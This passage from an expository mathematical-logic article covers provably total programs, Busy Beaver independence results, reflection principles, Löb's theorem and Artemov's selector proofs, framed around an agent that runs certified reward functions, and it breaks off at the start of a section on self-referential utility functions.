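Even for that program, PA can prove "it halts on 3", "it halts on 4" and every other statement of this kind. Freund (2017) notes in *Proof lengths for instances of the Paris–Harrington principle* that even a very weak theory proves every true statement of the form "there is a number such that" followed by a decidable condition. If a program halts on some input, a record of the run is enough to prove that it does. But a proof of Tot(e) is finite and can't include a separate record for each of infinitely many inputs, so it needs an argument that covers them all.

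A proof in T that G halts on a particular n may be short, because it only has to verify that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T. If T is consistent, such a proof exists for every n, but T cannot prove the general statement that G halts for all n.

In other cases, the separate proofs are extremely long unless the theory allows enough induction. Freund studies a statement about colourings that Paris and Leo Harrington proved to be true but unprovable in PA. A colouring here gives one of k colours to each n-element subset of {0, …, N − 1}. Call a set large if the number of its elements is at least its smallest member. The Paris–Harrington principle is that for all k, m and n there is an N for which every such colouring has a large set of at least m numbers whose n-element subsets all have the same colour.

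Freund considers n colours and m = n + 1. If induction may use only statements with some fixed number of alternating quantifiers, the length of the shortest proof that a suitable N exists for n eventually exceeds every function that PA certifies. PA can prove that whenever this restricted theory proves that a suitable N exists, one does. A program that PA certifies can therefore take such a proof and find a suitable N. If a function that PA certifies bounded the lengths of the proofs, another such function would bound the smallest suitable N, but the smallest suitable N outgrows every function that PA certifies.

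A primitive recursive procedure can write out the proofs if the theory allows more induction as n increases. This also holds for the function F_ε0, which lies just beyond the functions PA can prove total. Freund shows that "F_ε0(n) has a value" has no short proof using induction on formulas with n alternating quantifiers, but that a primitive recursive procedure can write a proof using induction on formulas with n + 1. PA can therefore prove the statement for each particular n, but no single PA proof covers every n.

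Freund's lower bounds apply only when n is "sufficiently large", and he acknowledges that this threshold may be too large to matter in practice.

### One function, several programs

Whether T can prove a program total depends on the program, not just on the function it computes. If T is consistent, G returns 0 on every input, but T cannot prove Tot(G). T can prove that Tot(G) implies Con(T), so a proof of Tot(G) would give T a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The one-line program "return 0" computes the same function, and T proves it total immediately, but T cannot prove that the two programs are equivalent.

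In *Provably Recursive Functions and Sigma02*, Friedman (2021) gives a general way to replace programs like G. Suppose PA can prove a program e total when given an extra axiom, a true statement that every number passes some primitive recursive test. Con(PA) is such an axiom, since it is equivalent to the statement that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. A new program runs e on its input while testing 0, 1, 2 and so on. It returns 0 if it finds a number that fails the test before e halts.

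PA can prove that the new program is total without assuming the axiom, because e halts if the axiom is true and the search finds a counterexample if it is false. Since the axiom is true, the search never succeeds and the new program returns whatever e returns. Adding Con(PA) to PA therefore lets a system certify more programs, including the version of G for PA, but no new functions, whereas adding Tot(d) does give it a new function.

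The same distinction applies to a program that follows a Goodstein sequence until it reaches 0. If the program returns the number of steps, PA cannot prove total any program that computes the same function. If it returns 0 instead, PA still cannot prove it total, but an engineer can replace it with "return 0".

### How small an unprovable program can be

The programs d and G are fairly complicated because both contain a proof checker. Research on busy beavers gives a better idea of how simple a program can be when a theory cannot settle its behaviour. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. These machines receive no input, but it is easy to turn the question of whether one halts into a question about totality. For any machine M, there is a program that on input n runs M for n steps,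 loops forever if M has halted, and otherwise returns 0. This program is total exactly when M never halts.

In 2024, Coq accepted a proof that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but the proof enumerates only 181,385,789 of them, because it fills in a machine's instructions only as the machine reaches them. Programs called deciders then try to determine whether each machine halts. Almost all of the deciders work by finding a set of configurations that includes the starting one and no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave.

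Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. In July 2026, contributors finished translating the whole proof into Lean. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) credits Anthropic's Claude with translating all but two of the machines.

Nobody has determined BB(6). Blanchard and colleagues list six-state machines for which they expect the halting question, still open, to be mathematically hard to settle. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so proving the value of BB(25) would require settling that conjecture too.

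Even ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are far stronger than PA, cannot settle whether some machines halt. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest such machine known at the start of November 2026 has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov announced it on 21 October, along with a formal verification written in Rocq (formerly Coq) with Claude's help. The machine searches all proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove this. Adding the axiom of choice doesn't help, because ZF and ZFC prove the same machines non-halting.

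The machine has 215 states and two symbols, so its table needs only 430 instructions. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson's first such machine, in 2016, had 7,910 states. The record was 432 states in August 2025, and people broke it four times between 11 and 21 October 2026. ZF can prove everything about numbers that PA can, so PA cannot prove that the 215-state machine runs forever either. The machine is also smaller than the 372-state one that Matthew House built specifically for PA in February 2026.

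A machine with thousands of states may have a short proof that it halts if it only counts to a million, so size alone does not make a program unprovable. The records give only an upper limit on the size at which the first unprovable machine appears. For ZFC, that size is between 6 and 215 states. The lower limit is 6 because the proof for five states uses only methods that ZF allows. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson conjectures that set theory cannot determine BB(20) and that PA cannot determine BB(10).

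## Why a system cannot prove that everything it certifies halts

Suppose an agent has a standing rule to run any reward function whose certificate its checker accepts. The rule never leaves the agent stuck in a loop if T meets the following condition, the blanket guarantee:

For every program e, if T proves Tot(e), then e is total.

A certificate covers one program, while the blanket guarantee covers every program that T can certify, including those nobody has written yet. The guarantee is a reflection principle for all the sentences Tot(e) at once. T can express it, because "T proves Tot(e)" means that some number encodes a valid proof. But no consistent theory that contains IΣ1 can prove its own blanket guarantee.

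The agent's rule is a program M that takes a program e, a supposed certificate p and an input x. If p is a valid proof in T of Tot(e), M runs e on x and returns the result. Otherwise it returns 0. Checking p always finishes, so M can loop only when p certifies e and e loops on x. M is therefore total exactly when the blanket guarantee holds.

### The guarantee and 1-consistency

The blanket guarantee holds exactly when T is 1-consistent, meaning that every search T proves will succeed does succeed. One direction is the familiar fact that a 1-consistent theory proves Tot(e) only if e is total.

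For the other direction, suppose the guarantee holds and T proves that some search succeeds, in the form "there is a number s such that R(s)", where a machine can decide R. Consider a program that ignores its input, tests R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on, and returns 1 as soon as a test succeeds. T proves that this program is total, because T proves that a suitable s exists and that the program reaches any given number after finitely many steps. By the guarantee, the program really is total. It can halt only by finding a suitable s, so the search succeeds.

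The same construction shows that the diagonal program d is total only if T is 1-consistent. If T is not 1-consistent, it proves that some hopeless search succeeds, so it certifies a program that runs this search and halts on no input at all. Let n encode the certificate. On input n, d runs the program and never returns. (A certified program that loops on only some inputs might happen to halt on n, which is why the argument uses one that always loops.)

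These arguments need very little arithmetic. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) gives a general version of the equivalence that holds in elementary arithmetic, a theory weaker than IΣ1. T can therefore prove that its blanket guarantee, its 1-consistency, Tot(M) and Tot(d) are equivalent. If it could prove any one of them, it could prove the others.

For fragments of PA, the guarantee is also equivalent to the totality of a single function in the fast-growing hierarchy. *A Uniform Characterization of Σ₁-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (Freund, 2015) shows this for theories that allow induction on statements with up to n quantifiers, where n is at least 2. For n = 2, the function is F_(ω^ω), the first in the hierarchy that the theory cannot prove total. IΣ1 can prove that the two statements are equivalent, but it cannot prove either one.

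### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it does not prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. The blanket guarantee implies Con(T), so T cannot prove the guarantee either.

Take a program that loops forever on every input. T proves that this program is not total. If T also proved the guarantee, it would prove that the program has no certificate. But if T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, so the program would have a certificate. By proving that there is no certificate, T would therefore prove its own consistency.

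The same conclusion also follows from the program d. If T proved the guarantee, it would prove Tot(d), which no consistent T can do.

Some limits of this kind are stricter than Gödel's theorem. Buss presents a theorem by Jeff Paris and Alex Wilkie about a theory that has exponentiation but allows induction only on statements with bounded quantifiers. This theory cannot prove even the consistency of Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory with a few basic axioms for addition and multiplication and no induction.

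### A consistent theory that certifies a looping program

Let U be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, then so is U, since otherwise PA could refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA). However, U is not 1-consistent.

Suppose a reward function searches for a proof of a contradiction in PA and returns 1 when it finds one. U certifies that this function halts because the axiom states that the search succeeds, and U also proves that the reward is always 1. If PA is consistent, the function never halts, and an agent that relies on U and runs the function waits forever.

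Running the program would not reveal the error, because after a million failed tests U still proves that a later one will succeed. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) shows that a consistent theory T containing IΣ1 stays consistent when one adds both the claim that T is inconsistent and, for each number n separately, the claim that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction. U therefore proves that the search succeeds while also ruling out each number individually.

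This is possible because the axioms of U also have unintended interpretations. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true. If PA is consistent, every model of U contains elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, called non-standard numbers. The "proof of a contradiction" that U refers to is one of these numbers, and it doesn't correspond to any finite text.

U fails because its new axiom contradicts the true statement that the search never succeeds. In general, T is 1-consistent exactly when it remains consistent after adding every true statement of the form "this search never succeeds". *On Shavrukov's non-isomorphism theorem for diagonalizable algebras* (2021) notes that elementary arithmetic can prove this equivalence.

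Adding Con(T) to a 1-consistent theory T is not enough to prove the blanket guarantee for T. The 1-consistency of T implies that T + Con(T) is consistent. If T + Con(T) were inconsistent, T would prove that a search for a contradiction in T succeeds. Since T is 1-consistent, the search would succeed and T would be inconsistent, which is impossible. T + Con(T) can reproduce this argument, so if it proved the guarantee for T, it would also prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) uses the same implication to show limits on what uniform proofs can achieve.

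### Löb's theorem

Even for a single program C, T can prove "if T proves Tot(C), then C is total" only when it already proves Tot(C). This follows from Martin Löb's theorem of 1955.

Write □A for "T proves A" and A → B for "if A, then B". The proof relies on three conditions, which Grobner notes hold for the standard definition of provability in any theory that contains IΣ1:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
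- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

The first condition holds because any particular proof can be verified step by step in T. The second holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. The third is that the reasoning behind the first can be carried out in T.

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The proof uses a sentence B that refers to its own provability. Gödel's method for constructing such sentences gives a B for which T proves that B is equivalent to □B → A. Suppose that T proves □A → A. Then:

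1. T proves B → (□B → A), because of how B was chosen.
2. T proves □B → (□□B → □A), by the first condition and two uses of the second.
3. T proves □B → □A, because the third condition supplies □□B whenever □B holds.
4. T proves □B → A, because it proves □A → A by assumption.
5. T proves B, because B is equivalent to □B → A.
6. T proves □B by the first condition, and therefore proves A by step 4.

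Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is 0 = 1. Con(T) is the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, Con(T) is equivalent in T to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

When A is Tot(e), the theorem implies that T proves "if T certifies e, then e is total" only for programs that T already certifies, so proving this conditional never lets T certify more programs. PA proves the conditional for S, which sums a list, because it proves Tot(S). For C, PA proves the conditional only if it proves the Collatz conjecture. PA does not prove the conditional for the program that counts the steps of a Goodstein sequence, even though that program is total.

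A designer could add the blanket guarantee for T as a new axiom. If T is 1-consistent, the resulting theory is stronger and consistent, but it does not prove its own guarantee. The designer could instead add an axiom that asserts the guarantee for the whole new theory, including the axiom itself. But then Löb's theorem applies to every sentence Tot(e), so the new theory certifies every program, including those it can prove loop forever. The theory is therefore inconsistent, and its certificates are no evidence that a program halts.

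### Certificates already in hand

Löb's theorem concerns the claim that some certificate exists. The situation is different for a particular certificate. For every number p and every program e, T proves:

If p encodes a proof in T of Tot(e), then e is total.

If p encodes such a proof, then T proves Tot(e), and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, T can show this by a finite check, and the conditional is true because its condition is false. According to Gadsby, Gödel was the first to notice that theories prove these statements.

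In practice, a system that has accepted p doesn't need the conditional, because p is already a proof of Tot(e) from the system's own axioms. The system can run e with as much confidence as it has in T. For each particular e and p, T also proves that M halts on every input x. But T cannot prove the general statement that M halts for all e, p and x, including certificates the system has not seen.

Gadsby points out that even a weak theory can prove "for every p, T proves that if p is a valid certificate for e, then e is total". So T proves this too. It does not follow that T proves "for every p, if p is a valid certificate for e, then e is total". To get from the first statement to the second, T would have to prove in general that whatever it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out.

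A proof that a certificate exists is also weaker than the certificate itself. "There is a proof of Tot(e) in T" means that a search for such a proof would succeed, and a theory that isn't 1-consistent may prove this statement even when it is false. For example, U proves that U contains a proof of 0 = 1, because it proves that PA does, but no such proof exists if PA is consistent. If T is 1-consistent and proves that a certificate exists, a search will find it, so a cautious system can run the search and check the result before running e.

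Gadsby describes a result by Elena Nogina that if T is 1-consistent, then for each particular number n, T proves "if n encodes a proof that T proves A, then A". Gadsby shows that, unlike with ordinary certificates, T cannot prove that it proves all of these statements.

### Willard's self-verifying theories

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic. Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that fall short of this and prove their own consistency. Their basic operations include subtraction and division. They describe multiplication as a relation between three numbers, but do not prove that it is total, meaning that every two numbers have a product.

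Such a theory can contain an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding an axiom of this kind to PA produces an inconsistent theory, by Gödel's second theorem, but Willard showed that his weaker theories remain consistent when they contain one.

Roughly speaking, multiplication matters because it produces long numbers quickly. Doubling the number 2 n times gives a number with n + 2 binary digits, while squaring it n times gives one with 2ⁿ + 1. A short proof that uses multiplication can therefore establish that extremely long numbers exist, including numbers long enough to encode complicated proofs. With addition alone, the length of the numbers grows only about as fast as the length of the proof.

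Some of Willard's theories prove that addition is total. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) discusses two that also prove their own consistency for semantic tableaux, a form of proof that breaks sentences into their parts and does not rely on lemmas. Both constructions fail if they also assume that multiplication is total.

This is a serious limitation for a system meant to certify reward functions. A theory that cannot prove multiplication total cannot certify a program that multiplies two arbitrary whole numbers, although IΣ1 can do so easily. Willard found that one of the constructions is compatible with the totality of a generalised form of floating-point multiplication, the rounded arithmetic that computers normally use, so a reward function that needs only rounded products might still have a certificate. But the same paper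 describes other limits. For example, PA proves a sentence that no consistent theory can prove if that theory also contains a certain axiom schema and proves that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

A theory's proof of its own consistency does not show that the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The reason to believe that Willard's theories are consistent is his mathematical argument from outside them. Even a valid proof of consistency would not establish the blanket guarantee, because a consistent theory such as U can certify a program that never halts.

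### Artemov's uniform proofs of consistency

Sergei Artemov keeps PA as it is and questions whether Con(PA) correctly expresses its consistency. Con(PA) is a single sentence about every x, and PA has no formula that picks out only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some models of PA, the sentence therefore also covers non-standard numbers, which do not encode real proofs. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov argues that this makes Con(PA) stronger than the consistency of PA. He proposes replacing it with an infinite series of statements, "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", one for each number n.

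PA proves each of these statements separately if it is consistent, but Artemov also requires a "selector proof", which has two parts. The first is a primitive recursive function s, the selector, that takes n and returns a PA proof of the statement about n. The second is a single PA proof that s always returns a correct proof. The selector has to be explicit, as Artemov (2024) explains in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*. If PA proved only that some proof exists for every n, we would have to assume that PA is 1-consistent to conclude that the proofs do exist.

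Given a derivation in PA, Artemov's selector computes a bound on the complexity of its formulas. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each bound there is a formula that defines truth for the sentences within it. The selector uses the formula for the computed bound to prove that every line of the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it is not one of the lines.

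Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency in the sense Hilbert intended when he called for consistency proofs in the 1920s. He also claims that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI and theorem provers. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because PA still doesn't prove Con(PA). Gadsby shows why the selector cannot yield such a proof. If all its proofs used some fixed finite set of PA's axioms, PA could combine them into a proof of Con(PA), but the selector needs stronger and stronger induction as the derivations become more complex.

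The main objection is that this kind of proof is too easy to obtain. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, credits Albert Visser with most of the technical facts behind the following argument. For each number n, any theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic proves that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If n does not encode such a proof, T can verify this. If n does encode one, T proves everything, including the false statement that n does not. IΣ1 can carry out this argument even for PA with the added axiom 0 = 1, which is plainly inconsistent.

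Heck stated the argument in terms of the existence of proofs, and Artemov replied that this was not his proposal. Heck answered that Artemov's own proof was an informal version of the same claim. An explicit selector does not avoid the difficulty either, because Grobner turns the two cases into a primitive recursive selector that works for every theory containing elementary arithmetic, consistent or not.

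Artemov accepts that the easy selector satisfies the formal definition but denies that it proves consistency, since it would return a "fake" proof if n encoded a contradiction. He requires a selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument that the theory is consistent, and the theory must be able to formalise that argument. He adds that the usual approach also relies on informal judgement. For example, J. Barkley Rosser's version of provability disregards a proof if an earlier proof establishes the opposite. Many theories can prove that they are consistent in this sense, but logicians reject it as a statement of consistency because of what it means.

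This reply is a reasonable account of what mathematicians count as a proof of consistency, but it is less useful for a machine. A checker receives only the selector and its formal verification, and an inconsistent theory can supply both. The checker does not judge whether the selector came from a genuine argument. Artemov acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

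Gadsby showed that if a machine can decide each statement in a series, T has a selector proof of the series exactly when T proves that Con(T) implies all of them. For the consistency of T itself, this only requires T to prove "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". Selector proofs are still useful for comparing theories, and PA can give them for the consistency of some theories slightly stronger than itself. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed that PA cannot do so for PA + Con(PA).

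Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, instead objects that results of this kind have long been familiar. For example, for each finite set of ZF's axioms, ZF has a separate proof that the set has a model. Chow sees no new philosophical insight in replacing Con(PA) with a weaker series of statements.

Even if one accepts Artemov's account of consistency, it does not guarantee that everything a system certifies halts. His 2024 paper extends selector proofs of consistency to every theory that contains PA and uses the same language, including U. U therefore has a selector proof of its own consistency, yet it certifies a reward function that never halts.

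### Uniform proofs that a program halts

Selector proofs also apply directly to halting. Instead of proving Tot(e), PA may be able to prove that a selector returns, for each input n, a proof that e halts on n. Gadsby's example is the program that counts the steps of a Goodstein sequence. PA cannot prove that this program is total, but it proves that, for each input, it can prove the program halts. An agent given 4 could therefore construct a proof that the program halts on 4 before running it.

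The agent still can't combine these proofs into a proof of Tot(e) in PA. To conclude that the program halts on every input, it would need to assume that PA is 1-consistent, meaning that whenever PA proves that a program halts on some input, the program does halt on that input.

Selector proofs also add only a limited range of functions. Gadsby proves that if PA has a selector proof that a function f is total, then for some α below ε0, f(n) eventually stays below F_ε0(F_α(n)). This bound allows F_ε0, which grows too fast for PA to prove it total in the ordinary way, but excludes the function that applies F_ε0 twice.

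## How a stronger theory can certify a whole weaker language

A theory T cannot prove that every program it certifies as total is in fact total, but a stronger theory often can. An agent that reasons in such a theory can therefore know in advance that every reward function T certifies will halt, including those nobody has written yet.

### One proof for every primitive recursive program

Let P be a small language for the primitive recursive functions. Its basic programs return 0, add 1 to a number, or pick one number out of several inputs. There are two ways to combine programs. Composition passes the outputs of some programs to another program. Recursion takes two programs g and h and makes a program f that follows these rules:

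f(0, x) = g(x)

f(m + 1, x) = h(m, f(m, x), x)

IΣ1 proves that each program in P is total. The basic programs halt immediately, and a composition of total programs is total. For recursion, Buss encodes lists as numbers. IΣ1 proves by induction on m that some number encodes the list f(0, x), f(1, x), …, f(m, x), where each value follows correctly from the one before. The proof for a whole program goes through its parts one at a time, so longer programs have longer proofs.

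However, IΣ1 cannot prove the single sentence "every program in P is total". Let E be the evaluator for P, which runs a program p in P on an input x. If IΣ1 proved the sentence, it would also prove that E is total. Every function that IΣ1 proves total is primitive recursive, so some program in P would compute E, and another program q in P would compute E(n, n) + 1. The list argument shows that this is impossible, because q run on its own text would have to output E(q, q) + 1, while E(q, q) is by definition that same output.

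PA does prove the sentence, by induction on the number of times a program uses composition or recursion. Programs that use neither are basic programs, which halt. Now suppose that every program with at most k uses halts on every input, and let f be a program with k + 1 uses. There are two cases, depending on the last one:

- If it is a composition, say f(x) = g(h(x)), then h has at most k uses, so it halts on x and returns some y. The program g also has at most k uses, so it halts on y.
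- If it is a recursion, then g halts on x, which gives f(0, x) a value. If f(m, x) has a value y, then h halts on m, y and x, which gives f(m + 1, x) a value. By a second induction, on m, f halts for every m.

So f halts on every input, and the first induction extends this to all of P.

IΣ1 allows the induction on m but not the outer induction on k. As in the proof for the Ackermann function, the outer induction uses a statement about every input, which has one more quantifier than IΣ1 allows for induction. The argument doesn't need full PA, because IΣ2 allows induction on statements with two alternating quantifiers.

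An agent that takes its reward functions only from P does not need a separate halting proof for each one. It only has to check that each function follows the grammar of P, because the one proof in PA covers every function that does.

### From fragments of PA to ZFC

The same approach works for an agent that accepts certificates in a weaker theory instead of programs in a restricted language. A stronger theory proves that every program certified in a fragment of PA always halts exactly when it proves that the matching function in the fast-growing hierarchy is total.

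| Theory of the certificates | Function whose totality is equivalent to the guarantee | A theory that proves the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| IΣ1 | F_ω | IΣ2 |
| IΣ2 | F_(ω^ω) | IΣ3 |
| IΣ3 | F_(ω^(ω^ω)) | IΣ4 |
| PA | F_ε0 | ZFC |

PA proves the guarantee separately for each fragment in this series, including IΣ1 and IΣ2, but it cannot prove a single sentence stating the guarantee for all of them. Any proof in PA uses finitely many axioms and so is a proof in one of the fragments. A guarantee for all the fragments at once would therefore be a guarantee for PA itself, which PA cannot prove.

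ZFC proves the guarantee for PA. The natural numbers form a set in ZFC, so ZFC can define truth for every arithmetical sentence, whereas PA can do so only for sentences up to some fixed complexity. ZFC then proves that the axioms of PA are true and that the rules of logic preserve truth. By induction on the length of proofs, everything PA proves is true, including every sentence Tot(e) that it proves.

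Suppose an agent reasons in ZFC but runs only reward functions that PA proves always halt. The agent can prove that every function this rule admits will halt. It would lose that guarantee if the rule admitted every program that ZFC proves always halts, because ZFC cannot prove that all such programs do halt. The PA rule excludes some programs that ZFC can prove always halt, such as the one that counts the steps of a Goodstein sequence.

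The restriction to PA excludes fairly little. According to *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023), logicians have confirmed that a great deal of mathematics can be done in IΣ1, or at least in PA. There are exceptions. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) notes that most of the concrete statements independent of PA are true sentences with the same "for all, there exists" form as Tot(e).

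### What the guarantee for PA costs

ZFC is much stronger than this purpose requires. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using only one assumption that goes beyond PA, namely that ε0 is well-founded, which means that no sequence of ordinals below ε0 decreases forever. These ordinals have finite notations, such as ω^(ω+1)·2 + 5, and a machine can compute which of two notations stands for the smaller ordinal. Gentzen assigned one of these ordinals to every proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into one with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating this would produce an endlessly decreasing sequence, which the assumption rules out. Walsh (2021) writes in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that nearly everyone regards the other principles in the proof as acceptable even by the strict standards of Hilbert, who wanted consistency proofs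 to use only finite methods.

The blanket guarantee for PA also requires an extra assumption. *A Uniform Characterization of Σ1-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (Freund, 2015) cites a 1991 proof of the guarantee that starts from primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of the functions that P computes. The proof adds the assumption that no primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε0 decreases forever.

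A small case helps show why people believe this. A decreasing sequence that starts at ω·3 + 5 can lower the 5 at most five times before it has to lower the 3. It may then jump to ω·2 + 1,000,000, but it can lower the million only finitely many times, and it can lower the multiple of ω only three times in all. Larger ordinals involve nested countdowns of this kind. PA can prove that decreasing sequences end below any particular tower of exponents, so the extra assumption is that they end for towers of every height.

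### Adding consistency or 1-consistency

Adding only Con(PA) to PA yields no new provably total functions, by Friedman's construction. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that a consistency statement is equivalent to a reflection principle restricted to statements that a decidable condition holds of every number. Con(PA) therefore guarantees that PA is right whenever it proves that some search never succeeds. Totality involves a further quantifier, since for every input there must exist a step at which the program halts, and Con(PA) does not guarantee that PA is right about statements of that form.

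Adding the 1-consistency of PA as an axiom does make it possible to prove new functions total. The new theory proves that F_ε0 is total and then, by ordinary induction, that F_(ε0+1), which applies F_ε0 repeatedly, is total too. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes this as the usual pattern: if one natural theory is essentially stronger than another, it proves the totality of some functions that grow faster than every function the weaker theory can prove total.

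A theory can prove another theory consistent without being able to certify every function that the other certifies. *Slow Reflection* (Freund, 2016) studies a weakened family of reflection principles for PA. Adding this family to PA makes a new function provably total. PA + Con(PA) cannot certify that function, yet it proves that the extended theory is consistent.

Adding a consistent theory's own consistency statement to it can also make it inconsistent. Let U be PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is U, but U + Con(U) is inconsistent because Con(U) implies Con(PA), which contradicts U's axiom. For this reason, *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) requires the starting theory to be 1-consistent.

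### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

In 1939 Alan Turing asked what happens if one keeps adding such axioms. The sequence starts with T₀ = PA, followed by T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on. T_ω combines all of these theories, and T_(ω+1) adds Con(T_ω). Writing down Con(T_ω) requires choosing a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Many programs produce the same list, but the choice of program affects what T_(ω+1) proves.

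Turing showed that for every true statement of the form "this search never succeeds", some choice leads to a proof of it by stage ω + 1. In a simplified version of the trick, a program lists the axioms of PA while searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and adds 0 = 1 to the list if it finds one. PA proves that if the listed theory is consistent, then the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA, so the listed theory's consistency statement appears to be another way of writing Con(PA). But nobody could know that the program lists only these axioms without already knowing that the conjecture is true. Walsh points out that Turing called his theorem "of no value" as a way of proving things.

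Repeatedly adding consistency statements does even less to prove totality. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (Frittaion, 2024) states a theorem of Solomon Feferman that, however far this continues, the resulting theories prove exactly what follows from PA and the true statements of the form "this search never succeeds". Statements of that form add no new provably total functions, so an agent that kept adding consistency statements would never certify a program for F_ε0.

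The theorem also covers local reflection, which adds "if PA proves A, then A" separately for each sentence A. It applies even though these axioms include "if PA proves Tot(e), then e is total" for every program e. If PA proves Tot(e), the axiom for e adds nothing. If PA does not, the axiom follows from the true statement that a search for a certificate never succeeds. The blanket guarantee is stronger because it is a single sentence about all programs.

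Feferman therefore used uniform reflection, which for each formula A(x) adds the single sentence "for every number x, if T proves A(x), then A(x)". In 1962 he proved that every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof in some progression of this kind. This result, Feferman's completeness theorem, implies that for every total program e, some progression proves Tot(e).

His own proof needed ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) find the exact lengths needed when any computable ordering may index the stages. To prove that a total program is total, an ordering of type ω + 1 (a copy of the natural numbers followed by one more item) always suffices, and for some total programs no shorter ordering suffices.

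None of this contradicts the undecidability of totality, because the theorem gives no way to recognise a safe progression. The simplest proof by Pakhomov and colleagues starts with a sentence such as Tot(e) and constructs a computable ordering that has no infinite descent exactly when the sentence is true. Reflection along this ordering then proves the sentence. If e loops on some input, the construction still produces a theory that proves Tot(e), even though Tot(e) is false. To trust the theory, an engineer would first have to know that the ordering has no infinite descent, which amounts to knowing that e is total.

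No program can make these choices for the engineer. Suppose a program listed only sound progressions, and enough of them to certify every total program. A second program could then search their proofs and list exactly the total programs, which is impossible.

An agent could instead make progress by choosing one standard notation for ordinals and repeatedly adding 1-consistency along it. *On the inevitability of the consistency operator* (2017) reports that the "for all, there exists" theorems of natural theories are often equivalent to what repeated 1-consistency proves over a weak base theory. But "natural" has no precise definition here, and any fixed rule for continuing eventually reaches its limit. If a program can list the axioms from all the stages, they form a single theory, and if that theory is 1-consistent, it cannot certify its own version of d.

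### Whether this only moves the trust elsewhere

Someone who doubts PA will not find a proof in ZFC reassuring, since ZFC proves everything about numbers that PA proves. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* suggests restating Gödel's second theorem as the claim that no theory proves the consistency of a stronger one. On that reading, support for a theory always rests on assumptions at least as open to doubt, and a sceptic can ask for a proof of those too.

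The objection is correct that no chain of proofs removes the need to trust some axioms, but the agent still gains something. Whether its reward functions halt depends on the 1-consistency of PA, while ZFC only supplies the proof that PA has this property. If ZFC turned out to be inconsistent, the agent would lose that proof, but this would not make any program with a certificate in PA loop forever. An agent that accepted certificates in ZFC would be at much greater risk, because an inconsistent ZFC would certify programs that never halt.

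The extra assumption is also specific. For PA it concerns descending sequences of ordinals below ε0, which people can study directly without accepting all of set theory. For P it is a slightly stronger form of induction than IΣ1 allows.

There is also some evidence in favour of much stronger theories. Walsh quotes the set theorist John Steel's observation that the known natural ways of strengthening set theory do not diverge in their consequences for arithmetic, even though some of the resulting theories contradict each other about sets. They therefore don't contradict each other about which programs halt. This evidence is not conclusive, because it rests on the examples studied so far, and theories can agree and still be wrong.

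The objection is stronger if the agent wants the same assurance about everything it proves in ZFC. It would then need axioms beyond ZFC, such as large-cardinal axioms, and would lack that assurance about what it proves with them.

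## Utility functions that refer to their own agent or to an endless future

The programs discussed so far mostly take a finite input and score it without calling the agent that uses the score. A designer may want a score that depends on what the agent would do next, or on whether something ever happens in an endless future. Such definitions can look complete and still produce a program that never returns a value.

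### Functions that simulate their own agent

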